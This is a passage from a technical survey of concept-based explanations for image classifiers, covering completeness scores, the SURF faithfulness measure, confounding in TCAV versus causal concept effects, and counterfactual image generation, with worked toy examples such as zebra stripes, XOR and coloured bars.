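Suppose a set of concepts really does match what the network uses. Many other sets will have the same completeness score. In the toy layer, we could replace body and stripes with two mixtures:

*b*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>

The mixtures keep all the information, because *a*<sub>1</sub> = (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)/2 and *a*<sub>2</sub> = (*b*<sub>1</sub> − *b*<sub>2</sub>)/2. In terms of the mixtures, the zebra logit is 1.5*b*<sub>1</sub> + 1.5*b*<sub>2</sub>, so both appear to matter equally, even though only the body matters in the original description.

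The same holds for any number of concepts. Let *c* be the list of concept scores and *T* any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix, *T*<sup>−1</sup>, can undo. If *g* recovers the output from *c*, then the map

*g*′(*c*′) = *g*(*T*<sup>−1</sup>*c*′)

recovers it from the mixed scores *c*′ = *Tc*. In a layer with 512 channels, 512 randomly chosen directions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so their scores contain everything in the layer. A high completeness score is therefore only interesting if the set of concepts is much smaller than the layer.

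This argument holds exactly for plain dot products, but Yeh and colleagues apply a threshold that discards different information for different directions. Some mixtures may also be easier than others for a map with 500 hidden units to use, and their search favours directions close to real patches. These choices narrow the range of possible concepts, but they favour concepts that are recognisable or easy for *g* to use, which may not be the ones *h* uses.

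*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity in the search for the hidden variables behind a dataset. If *a* is a concept vector and *Z* the list of hidden variables, then

⟨*a*, *Z*⟩ = ⟨*Ta*, *T*<sup>−⊤</sup>*Z*⟩

where the brackets denote a dot product and *T*<sup>−⊤</sup> is the transposed inverse of *T*. Changing the variables and the concept vector together leaves the concept's value the same for every input, so the data can't tell us which version is right.

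Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) worked out in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* when a discovery method is guaranteed to recover the components that generated the images, apart from their order and scale. PCA recovers them if they are uncorrelated, differ in variance and lie at right angles in the activation space. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions with statistically independent scores, doesn't need right angles, but the components must be independent and at most one can be normally distributed.

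Real concepts often break these conditions. In one of Leemann and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, a class whose photographs mostly have dark backgrounds. For correlated components, Leemann and colleagues propose methods that assume each component changes the image in a separate way, for example by affecting different pixels. Even if a method recovers the components of the images, a classifier may ignore some of them.

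In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this problem occurs, using artificial activations in a 100-dimensional space. They made each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions, using some directions far more often than others. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, called TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three still found almost none. TopK allows only a fixed number of active directions per input, so its results suggest that a strict enough constraint can identify the right set under favourable conditions.

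These autoencoders left 29% of the variance unexplained, so they were not complete, and the experiment is weaker than the mathematical argument. But it shows that the problem also occurs outside contrived mixtures. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values also scored almost as well as fully trained ones on an automated test of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90).

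### A test with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object to the map itself. They define faithfulness through a surrogate, a function *s* that computes the model's output from the explanation. The error is the average, over all inputs *x*, of

*d*(model output for *x*, *s*(explanation of *x*))

where *d* measures the difference between two outputs. The completeness score nearly fits this form, with *g* followed by *h* as the surrogate, except that it compares the result with the true label. Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements:

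- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use everything in the explanation, including the importance assigned to each concept. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the importances were wrong.
- The comparison should cover the outputs for all classes, not just the predicted or correct one.

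Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies each concept score by the concept's importance for a class and adds up the results to get that class's logit:

*ŷ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>i,k</sub> *p*<sub>i,k</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i,k</sub> is the score of concept *k* for class *i*, and α<sub>i,k</sub> is its importance. This surrogate needs no training. SURF reports the average error in the logits and the error in the probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

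To compare measures of faithfulness, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on the 101 object classes in Caltech-101. Its final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The perfect explanation has one concept per class. The concept's direction is the class's weight vector scaled to length 1, and its importance is the vector's original length. Multiplying the concept's score by its importance therefore gives the logit minus the constant. They also built a partly random explanation, with the same directions but random importances, and a fully random one, with both drawn at random.

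The table gives the share of images for which each surrogate predicted the same class as the network, averaged over ten runs. The trained map is modelled on Yeh and colleagues' *g*. ICE's surrogate reconstructs the activations without training.

| Explanation | Trained map | ICE's surrogate | Linear surrogate (SURF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.02% | 100% | 100% |
| Random importances | 9.02% | 100% | 97.5% |
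| Fully random | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The trained map did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. Neither the trained map nor ICE's surrogate uses the importances, so randomising them had no effect on either. With random importances, the linear surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but its probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. This is why Kumar and Ahuja want a comparison across all classes.

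SURF was bound to pass the first test, because for the perfect explanation its surrogate is identical to the network's final layer. That explanation is also useless to a person, because attributing the answer "zebra" to a high score in the zebra direction only restates the answer. Kumar and Ahuja accept that a faithfulness measure needs a separate check of whether people can understand the concepts.

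### Was the criterion wrong, or the map?

The two surprising results in the first column have different causes. The definition of completeness refers to the best possible map, and for the perfect explanation a perfect map exists. In this test, the map receives the score *p* for one class at a time and returns a list of 2,048 activations, from which the final layer computes that class's logit. Consider the map

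*g*(*p*) = *p* · *u*

where *u* is a fixed list of activations. It gives the correct logit for every class if the dot product of *u* with each class's weights equals the length of those weights. This is a system of 101 equations with 2,048 unknowns, so it has a solution as long as the weight lists are linearly independent.

The 9.02% is therefore the result of a training failure. A different training objective, which penalised errors in the logits directly, gave 6.13%. The failure may be partly due to Kumar and Ahuja's initial learning rate of 0.1, which is a hundred times the usual default for their optimiser. The experiment shows that a trained map can miss information that is plainly there. It doesn't show that Yeh and colleagues' published scores were wrong, because their map receives all the concept scores together.

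The 97.6% for random concepts may be a correct measurement, because even a single random direction can separate many classes if the activations for each class form a tight cluster. The problem with the criterion is that a set of directions can be sufficient without having any special role in the network, as this result illustrates. However, the map recovered little beyond the top class. Its logits were wrong by 168 on average, and its agreement on random concepts fell to 6.1% with the other training objective.

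The mixing argument also applies to SURF. The two mixtures of body and stripes reproduce the zebra logit exactly with weights of 1.5 each, so a linear surrogate would also have zero error. A simple surrogate shows that the concepts combine simply, but many sets of concepts can combine simply.

### A benchmark of seven discovery methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods. Besides those already described, they included CDISCO, which finds directions by singular value decomposition, and HU-MCD, a version of MCD that learns its concepts from image segments. Each method found five concepts per class. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

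| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method had an error of 0.195, so about a fifth of the probability was on the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, which is fair if an explanation has to reproduce all the probabilities. But four of the methods matched the network's predicted class on almost every image, so they did well if an explanation only has to account for that class.

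The result was similar on other networks. The lowest probability error was 0.226 on an Inception V3 and 0.567 on a VGG11. For a network that estimates people's ages, the estimates of the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own estimates were wrong by 5.14 years. Adding concepts often didn't help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number grew, and both levelled off.

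Some of the differences between methods reflect how well their importances suit a linear formula. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the final layer's weights along each direction, which is what the formula needs. For ICE, they used TCAV scores, which ignore the size of an effect. ConceptSHAP divides an accuracy among concepts, so multiplying its shares by concept scores shouldn't be expected to give a logit. Kumar and Ahuja also kept only five of ConceptSHAP's 100 concepts for each class, whereas a completeness score applies to the whole set. The benchmark shows that users can't calculate the output from these importances, but it doesn't show that the concepts lack the necessary information.

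Most of the methods also learn a class's concepts only from images of that class. SURF then applies those concepts to images of every class, and they may fit images of the other classes badly.

SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network itself computes weighted sums. At earlier layers, even the right concepts may fail a linear test. In the XOR example, the best weighted sum of the two concepts is no better than always answering 0.5, although their completeness score is 1.

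### A different claim

Completeness measures whether the concepts contain enough information to recover the model's output, even if the calculation is too complicated for a person to do in their head. A hospital may want to know whether its list of clinical signs covers everything an X-ray model responds to. It does not need a simple surrogate for this, because a complicated map that recovers the output would still show that the signs contain enough information. Someone who has to explain a single diagnosis to a patient needs more than that, so Kumar and Ahuja's first requirement is reasonable in that case.

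Similar disagreements arise over explanations that highlight parts of an input. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One criterion is whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted words are kept, and another is whether it changes when they are deleted. Suppose a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. An explanation that highlights only "awful" does well on the first criterion and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between criteria depends on what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it.

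### Bounding the missing information

Kůr and colleagues' bound on the error in the outputs also limits how much information the concepts can lack. They compare three errors, each the square root of an average squared difference. The model completeness error is the error of the best possible function from concept scores to the network's outputs. The fidelity error is the error when the discovery method's own decoder turns the scores back into activations and the rest of the network computes the output. The reconstruction error is the error in those activations. They prove that

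model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

where *L* is the same magnification factor as before, called the Lipschitz constant. The first inequality holds because the decoder and the rest of the network together form one function of the concept scores, and the best function can't be worse than this one.

For example, suppose the logit is 3*a*<sub>1</sub> + 4*a*<sub>2</sub>, so that *L* = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The only concept is *a*<sub>1</sub>, which is 0 or 1 equally often. When *a*<sub>1</sub> is 1, *a*<sub>2</sub> is 0.6 in 90% of images and 0.4 in the rest. When *a*<sub>1</sub> is 0, the proportions are reversed. The decoder always fills in the average, *a*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5.

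| Error | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | *a*<sub>2</sub> is always wrong by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Upper bound | 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fidelity | 4 × 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model completeness | 4 × 0.06 | 0.24 |

The best function does better than the decoder because it estimates *a*<sub>2</sub> from *a*<sub>1</sub>, using 0.58 when *a*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and 0.42 when it is 0, which gives a typical error of 0.06 in *a*<sub>2</sub>. This accuracy comes from a correlation in the data, as it did when *g* predicted a horse-shaped body from stripes. Measuring agreement with the network therefore removes the problem with labels but not the one with correlated concepts.

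The bound is useful because it doesn't depend on training a good map. If the reconstruction error and *L* are both small, the concepts must contain nearly all the information the outputs depend on. In tests on a ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues also trained other functions of the concept scores, which lowered the error by at most about 9% compared with the decoder. A better function could exist, since nobody can search all of them.

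Bhusal and colleagues obtain a bound on the predictions directly. The penalty in FACE is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A known inequality then gives

Σ<sub>i</sub> |*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ √(2 × KL divergence)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities for an image before and after reconstruction. If the divergence is 0.02, the sum is at most 0.2, so the probability error as Kumar and Ahuja define it is at most 0.1.

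### When contributions add up to the prediction

A set of concepts can determine the output even if we can't say how much each concept contributed. Kůr and colleagues therefore distinguish model completeness from attribution completeness, which requires the concepts' individual contributions, plus a baseline, to add up to the prediction.

Three ways to calculate a concept's contribution are insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input. Insertion adds the concept to an empty list and records the change in the output. Occlusion removes it from the full list and records the change. Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's score by the rate at which the output changes with that score. All three give the same contributions if the decoder followed by the rest of the network computes a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant. For example, if the reconstructed logit is 1 + 2*v*<sub>1</sub>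 + 3*v*<sub>2</sub>, and an image has *v*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *v*<sub>2</sub> = 2, the contributions are 2 and 6. Together with the baseline of 1, they add up to the logit of 9.

The contributions sum to the reconstructed logit, which may differ from the network's own logit. If the contributions sum to 9.0 and the network's logit is 9.4, the fidelity error is 0.4.

When concepts interact, the rules give different results. For example, the XOR formula *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> − 2*v*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> gives 0 when both concepts are present, and the baseline is also 0, so the contributions should sum to 0. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 1, which sums to 2. Occlusion and gradient-times-input each give −1 per concept, which sums to −2. All three totals are wrong even though the concepts are complete.

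Kůr and colleagues found sizeable gaps of this kind with a nonlinear decoder. With 50 concepts at the last layer before the logits, the sum of the occlusion contributions differed from the reconstructed logit by about 4.5, compared with 0.09 for gradient-times-input. ConceptSHAP's shares always add up to a score for a whole dataset, so they don't break down the logit of any one image.

Even when contributions add up exactly to the logit, they don't identify the network's own concepts. For a zebra with *a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the original description of the toy network attributes the whole logit of 3 to the horse-shaped body. The description that uses the mixtures is also exact, but it has *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and *b*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so it attributes the whole logit to "body plus stripes".

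### How to read a high or low score

A high score on held-out images supports only the conclusion that, for similar images, the concept scores contain enough information to recover most of the labels that the network gets right. Before crediting the chosen concepts, an analyst should run the same procedure on an equal number of random directions. If these score about as well, the result is little evidence for the chosen concepts in particular. Testing the trained map on images that break the usual correlations, such as striped sofas and plain horses, also helps, because a map that has learned to infer a horse's body from stripes will fail on them.

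A low score is harder to interpret, because the concepts may lack information or the map may have trained badly. A positive control can help distinguish these causes. At the final layer, the control could be the class weights used in Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation, since their scores contain the logits. If the map succeeds with the control but fails with the proposed concepts, the analyst has good reason to look for missing concepts. But even an accurate score of 0 doesn't mean that the network ignores the concepts tested. In the XOR example, either concept alone scores 0, although adding or removing it always changes the output.

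## Why might a detected concept not cause the prediction?

Correlated concepts can inflate a completeness score and similarly distort other explanations. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a training set in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. A powerful enough network trained on varied enough photographs can learn to recognise bicycles without relying on the cars, but many explanation methods would still list "car" as a reason for the prediction.

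Suppose half of the photographs contain a car, half contain a bicycle, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 90% of the photographs with a car also contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without a car. A perfect bicycle classifier that outputs 1 or 0 therefore averages 0.9 on photographs with a car and 0.1 on the others, a difference that comes entirely from the bicycles.

This is an example of confounding, in which a correlation between two concepts makes one appear to have the other's effect. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with birds. A network may detect red plumage in every picture of a cardinal, but its prediction may depend on the crest.

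Collecting more photographs of the same kind may not show which concept a network uses. If cars and bicycles always appeared together, a network that detected only cars would give the same outputs as one that detected only bicycles. No statistic based on those photographs and outputs could tell the two networks apart, so someone would have to find or make a photograph with a car and no bicycle.

### From concepts to image to output

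Goyal and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

concepts → image → classifier output

The first arrow runs from concepts to the image because it describes how the image was produced. A photograph shows a car because there was a car in the street, although a network works in the other direction and detects the car from the image. The idea comes from earlier work on handwriting, in which a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. In a photograph, the causes include the objects, the background, the lighting and the camera.

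The graph also has a dashed line between "car" and "bicycle". It stands for other concepts that affect both, such as a city setting. In equations, the process is

(*C*<sub>0</sub>, …, *C*<sub>k</sub>) = *q*(*u*)

*I* = *G*(*C*<sub>0</sub>, …, *C*<sub>k</sub>, *e*)

Each *C* is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. The random input *u* determines which concepts occur together, and *e* determines everything else about the image *I*. The classifier then outputs *f*(*I*). Nobody has a full description of *G*, the process that turns a street into a photograph, although anyone with access to the network can run *f*.

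The graph ends with the classifier's prediction, not the true label. Bjøru and colleagues stress that an image causes a prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat the image as a cause of the property being predicted. Whether stripes cause the prediction "zebra" depends on the network, and a concept that has nothing to do with zebras could also cause it.

### Setting a concept instead of observing it

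Selecting photographs that contain a car also selects many that contain a bicycle. An intervention avoids this by adding or removing a car regardless of what else is in the scene. In the equations, *q* first generates all the concepts, then the intervention do(*C*<sub>0</sub> = 1) overwrites the value of *C*<sub>0</sub> and leaves the other concepts unchanged, and *G* makes the image from the result.

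The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the difference between two averages:

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

E stands for the average over all images that the process could produce. The plain conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, looks almost the same:

ConExp = E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 1] − E[*f*(*I*) | *C* = 0]

For the perfect bicycle classifier, ConExp for "car" is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Putting a car into every photograph doesn't change how many contain a bicycle, so the average output is 0.5. Removing every car also gives 0.5, so CaCE is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

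CaCE is what statisticians call the average treatment effect. *Causal Models*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrated Inferences*, treats a causal effect in a single case as the difference between two possible outcomes. Usually we can observe only one of them, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. With a classifier, we can observe both by running it on two images, so the hard part is making the second image.

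The result also depends on how we make that image. The classifier may respond differently if we paste the same cut-out car into every photograph than if we send a real car down the street and photograph it. A CaCE value therefore applies to a particular classifier and a particular way of making the images.

### Can one concept change alone?

CaCE assumes that we can change one concept and leave the others as they were. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail if concepts are mutually exclusive. For example, a bar can't become red and stay green, so colour has to be one concept with two values. Other concepts depend on each other by definition, so we can't remove "animal" from a picture and keep "zebra".

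The assumption is also questionable when one concept causes another. Bjøru and colleagues draw causal arrows between concepts, so an intervention on one concept can change the concepts it causes. If age causes grey hair, making a person older may also turn their hair grey.

The two approaches can give different answers for the same network. Consider a classifier that outputs "young" for everyone without grey hair. Making a young, dark-haired person older has no effect if their hair stays the same. If ageing turns the hair grey in 60% of cases, it lowers the average "young" output by 0.6. Both answers are correct, since the first is the effect of age apart from hair and the second includes the effect through hair. Someone investigating age discrimination would probably want both.

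### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues tested their argument on noisy images that each contained one bar. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because they generated the images, they could change a bar's colour without changing its position or width. They averaged the resulting changes in the network's output to get the exact CaCE.

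In the first experiment, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when only the colour in an image changed. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

They then trained networks on datasets with other colour splits. The table adds the conditional difference we would expect from a perfect classifier that ignored colour, if both orientations were equally common.

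| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | CaCE | Conditional difference | Expected if the network ignored colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The conditional difference depends almost entirely on the dataset. In the last three rows, the networks relied on colour, but the difference was at most 0.05 higher than a network that ignored colour would have produced, so it could hardly have distinguished the two kinds of network.

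Goyal and colleagues say that TCAV overestimates the importance of colour, but TCAV and CaCE are on different scales. CaCE measures how much the output changes and is 0 when there is no average effect, while TCAV counts positive signs and has a neutral value of 0.5. The difference between a TCAV score of 0.96 and a CaCE of 0.47 therefore doesn't measure TCAV's error, and a TCAV score of 1.00 is compatible with a positive effect of any size. TCAV's failures are the cases where colour had no effect, in which its score should have been close to 0.5 but was 0.76 with the 60/40 split and 1.0 with the 90/10 split.

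### How the colour score can reach 1

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class probably fooled TCAV, but they don't work out how. A layer with two activations shows one way it could happen. Let the first activation be 1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one, and the second be 1 for red and −1 for green. The logit for "horizontal" equals the first activation, so the network ignores colour. With the 90/10 split and equally common orientations, the images are:

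| Image | Share of images | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Red, horizontal | 45% | (1, 1) |
| Green, horizontal | 5% | (1, −1) |
| Red, vertical | 5% | (−1, 1) |
| Green, vertical | 45% | (−1, −1) |

Nine in ten red bars are horizontal, so the mean activations for red are (0.8, 1). For green, they are (−0.8, −1). A pattern CAV for "red" is the difference between them:

(0.8, 1) − (−0.8, −1) = (1.6, 2)

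The true direction of colour is (0, 1), but the CAV also points towards "horizontal". The gradient of the logit is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is 1.6, or about 0.62 once we scale the CAV to length 1. The sensitivity is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1. Repainting a bar never changes the logit, so CaCE is 0.

Completeness scores can be misleading too. Someone who knows only the colour can guess the orientation correctly 90% of the time, so colour alone has a completeness score of (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The CAV's dot products with the four kinds of image, in the order of the table, are 3.6, −0.4, 0.4 and −3.6. All four are different, so a flexible enough map can recover the orientation every time, which would give a vector labelled "red" a completeness score of 1 in a network that ignores red.

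The sensitivity of 1.6 is also the conditional difference in the logit, which averages 0.8 for red bars and −0.8 for green ones. This is no coincidence. Whenever the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, the gradient ∇*h* is the same everywhere, and

∇*h* · (mean for red − mean for green) = average logit for red − average logit for green

At such a layer, TCAV with a pattern CAV gives the sign, but not the size, of the conditional difference within the concept examples. With a 60/40 split, the CAV would be (0.4, 2), and the score would still be 1. In a real network, the gradient can vary between images and the CAV contains sampling error, so a score such as 0.76 is not surprising.

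Confounding can also reverse the sign of a real effect. Suppose the logit is *a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.5*a*<sub>2</sub>, so that repainting a green bar red always raises it by 1. If the analyst's red examples are mostly vertical, reversing the earlier 90/10 split, the CAV is (−1.6, 2). The sensitivity is then −1.6 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.6 before scaling and the TCAV score is 0, so an auditor would conclude that red lowers the logit.

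### Choosing examples to remove the error

In the bars example, the solution is to use concept examples with the same mix of orientations in both groups. If half of the red bars and half of the green bars are horizontal, the orientations cancel, and the CAV is (0, 2). Using only horizontal bars also works, since (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking the examples from a single class for this reason. They warn that a pattern CAV otherwise represents a mixture of the confounder and the features that should determine the class.

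The corrected CAV has a sensitivity of exactly zero, so a tiny error in the vector would make the sensitivities in this network all positive or all negative. Schrouff and colleagues found this pattern in their own tests, which included the bars, with irrelevant concepts typically scoring 0 or 1 rather than 0.5. An analyst should therefore check the size of the sensitivities even after balancing the examples.

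A filter CAV can avoid the error without balanced examples. The second activation encodes the colour perfectly, so an unpenalised classifier gives it all the weight, and the resulting CAV is (0, 1). The filter CAV is therefore preferable here, although pattern CAVs are usually recommended for sensitivity tests. That recommendation assumes that other features are unrelated to the concept in the examples.

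However, the filter CAV can lose its advantage when it is fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so spreads some of the weight to the correlated activation. With λ equal to a tenth of the number of examples, the weight on orientation is about 17% of the weight on colour, which is enough to make every sensitivity positive and bring the TCAV score back to 1.

If the layer has discarded colour, even an unpenalised classifier can predict colour only from orientation, so its CAV is labelled "red" but is (1, 0), the direction for "horizontal". Its accuracy is 90% on images with the original split, within the 80 to 95% range that Nicolson and colleagues report as typical. On balanced images, its accuracy falls to 50%, which shows that the layer doesn't represent colour.

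Another approach is to correct several CAVs together. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed pattern CAVs for facial attributes and found that concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar vectors. They added a penalty that pushes the vectors towards right angles. In the bars example, the pattern CAVs for "red" and "horizontal" are (1.6, 2) and (2, 1.6), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Turning both by the same amount until they are at right angles gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the correct directions. This works here because the network's own directions are at right angles and the error is symmetrical. If the true directions were not at right angles, the same correction would introduce an error.

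All of these corrections are easier in a dataset of bars, which has only two concepts to consider. An analyst balancing street photographs needs examples of the rare combinations and has to know which other concepts matter, since balancing cars against bicycles doesn't correct for traffic lights.

### Artifacts that a network never saw

Confounding can come from the test data even if the training data were free of it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope-lens artifact. They then inserted the artifact into test images, mostly of melanoma, and varied its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network could not have learned to use the artifact as a shortcut, a linear probe's score for it rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total importance assigned to 18 concepts and classes.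 The scores of the two kinds of CAV fluctuated but stayed high.

In a second test, the network had learned to use the lens as a shortcut. The team added a timestamp that the network had never seen, mostly to images that also contained the lens. The pattern CAV gave the timestamp about 9% of the importance, while the filter CAV gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the test set.

Rane and colleagues propose measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. Their method, ICON, gave both unseen artifacts less than 1% of the importance near the output. Across networks trained to rely more and more on the lens, its share of the importance at the logits rose from about 0 to 43%.

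These results are strong evidence that probes and CAVs can pick up correlations from the test data. However, ICON doesn't intervene on anything, and it can account only for the concepts on its list. The assumption that an unseen artifact is unimportant holds only for learned shortcuts. Pasting a lens into a photograph could still change the prediction by accident, and CaCE would count that change.

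### When the average effect is zero

CaCE can also miss a concept that matters. In the XOR example, each of two independent concepts is present half the time, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is. If we set concept 1 to present, the output is 1 only when concept 2 is absent, which is half the time. If we set concept 1 to absent, the output is 1 only when concept 2 is present, also half the time:

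CaCE = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

Concepts 1 and 2 both have a CaCE of 0, yet changing either one changes the output for every image. Adding concept 1 raises the output by 1 when concept 2 is absent and lowers it by 1 when concept 2 is present, so the effects cancel on average.

A CaCE of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a network ignores a concept. Every individual effect is 0 in the bars example, but 1 or −1 in the XOR example. Averaging the absolute values gives 0 for the bars and 1 for XOR. An analyst who has made pairs of images already has the individual differences, and should look at their distribution before averaging them.

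The average also depends on how common the other concepts are. If concept 2 were present in 90% of images, the CaCE of concept 1 would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, even though the classifier would be the same.

Bjøru and colleagues use the probability of sufficiency instead of an average effect. Among cases where both the concept and the predicted class are absent, it is the probability that adding the concept would produce that prediction:

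P(output would be 1 under do(*C* = 1), given *C* = 0 and output = 0)

In the XOR example, if concept 1 is absent and the output is 0, concept 2 must also be absent. Adding concept 1 then always changes the output to 1, so the probability is 1. The probability is 0 for a concept that the network ignores, but also for one that only ever lowers the output, so an analyst needs to test removing the concept as well.

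Sometimes removing one concept doesn't change the prediction because another is enough to produce it. Suppose a classifier predicts "bicycle" if it detects either wheels or handlebars. In a photograph with both, the prediction changes only if both are removed. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales (2026) criticises existing causal methods for considering only single concepts, and searches for the smallest sets of concepts that are causally relevant to a prediction.

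### In defence of TCAV

Only the CAV in TCAV relies purely on correlations, because it comes from differences between example images, though Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as a whole this way. The directional derivative comes from the network itself and measures how the logit changes when the activations move along the CAV. In the bars example, a step along (1.6, 2) raises the "horizontal" logit for every image, so the score of 1 is correct for that vector, but it is a mistake to call the vector "red".

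Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a way to quantify the influence of "striped" on the prediction of "zebra", and say it perturbs data points towards a concept. This wording suggests a stronger claim than the calculation supports, because the calculation perturbs only the activations and doesn't guarantee that the perturbation corresponds to stripes in a photograph.

TCAV did better in the caption experiment, perhaps because of how the examples were designed. All the pixels outside the caption were shuffled, so a CAV for the word "cab" was unlikely to pick up the appearance of a cab.

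A high TCAV score can also reflect a real sensitivity that barely changes the output. Suppose a network with two classes has a single logit, and repainting a bar raises it from 5 to 5.1. The probability then rises from 0.9933 to 0.9939. If the same happens for every image, the TCAV score is 1, but CaCE is 0.00 when rounded to two decimals. A developer who wants to know whether colour affects the logit at all may prefer the TCAV score, while a user who cares about the predictions can ignore such a small effect.

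The published results for the bars don't show how much of the high TCAV score came from a confounded CAV and how much from a weak response to colour. Recomputing the CAV with balanced examples would help separate the two. If the sensitivities fell to about zero, the high score came from the choice of original examples. If they stayed clearly positive, the logit does respond to colour.

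## How can a concept's causal effect be measured?

Even a CAV corrected with balanced examples only shows how the network responds to a shift in its activations. Measuring a concept's causal effect requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept, and researchers have made such pairs in several ways.

### Exact edits

Goyal and colleagues made exact pairs by building datasets whose images they could regenerate. One dataset contained the coloured bars. Another, COCO-Miniplaces, combined photographs of rooms with a cut-out object, such as a dog. A network had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was the presence of the object. They always pasted the same object at the same size and position, so they could produce every photograph with and without it.

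The experiment used bathrooms and showers because networks easily confuse them. When the scenes were easy to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object and its effect was zero. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in the dataset contained the object, adding it raised the "bathroom" output by 0.694 on average.

Nobody can retake an ordinary street photograph with everything the same except the car. Researchers in other fields often handle this problem by adjusting statistically for confounders, but Goyal and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the confounders between a concept and a photograph. They propose generating the image without the car instead.

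### Two estimates from one generator

The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. In a conditional VAE, both networks also receive labels, here the class and the concept, so the code only has to record what the labels leave out, such as the layout of the room. If we keep the code and change the concept label, ideally only the concept in the image changes.

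Goyal and colleagues use the VAE in two ways. The decoder estimate starts from a random code *z* and a class label *l*. The decoder *D* produces one image with the concept and one without, and the effect is the average of

*f*(*D*(*z*, *l*, 1)) − *f*(*D*(*z*, *l*, 0))

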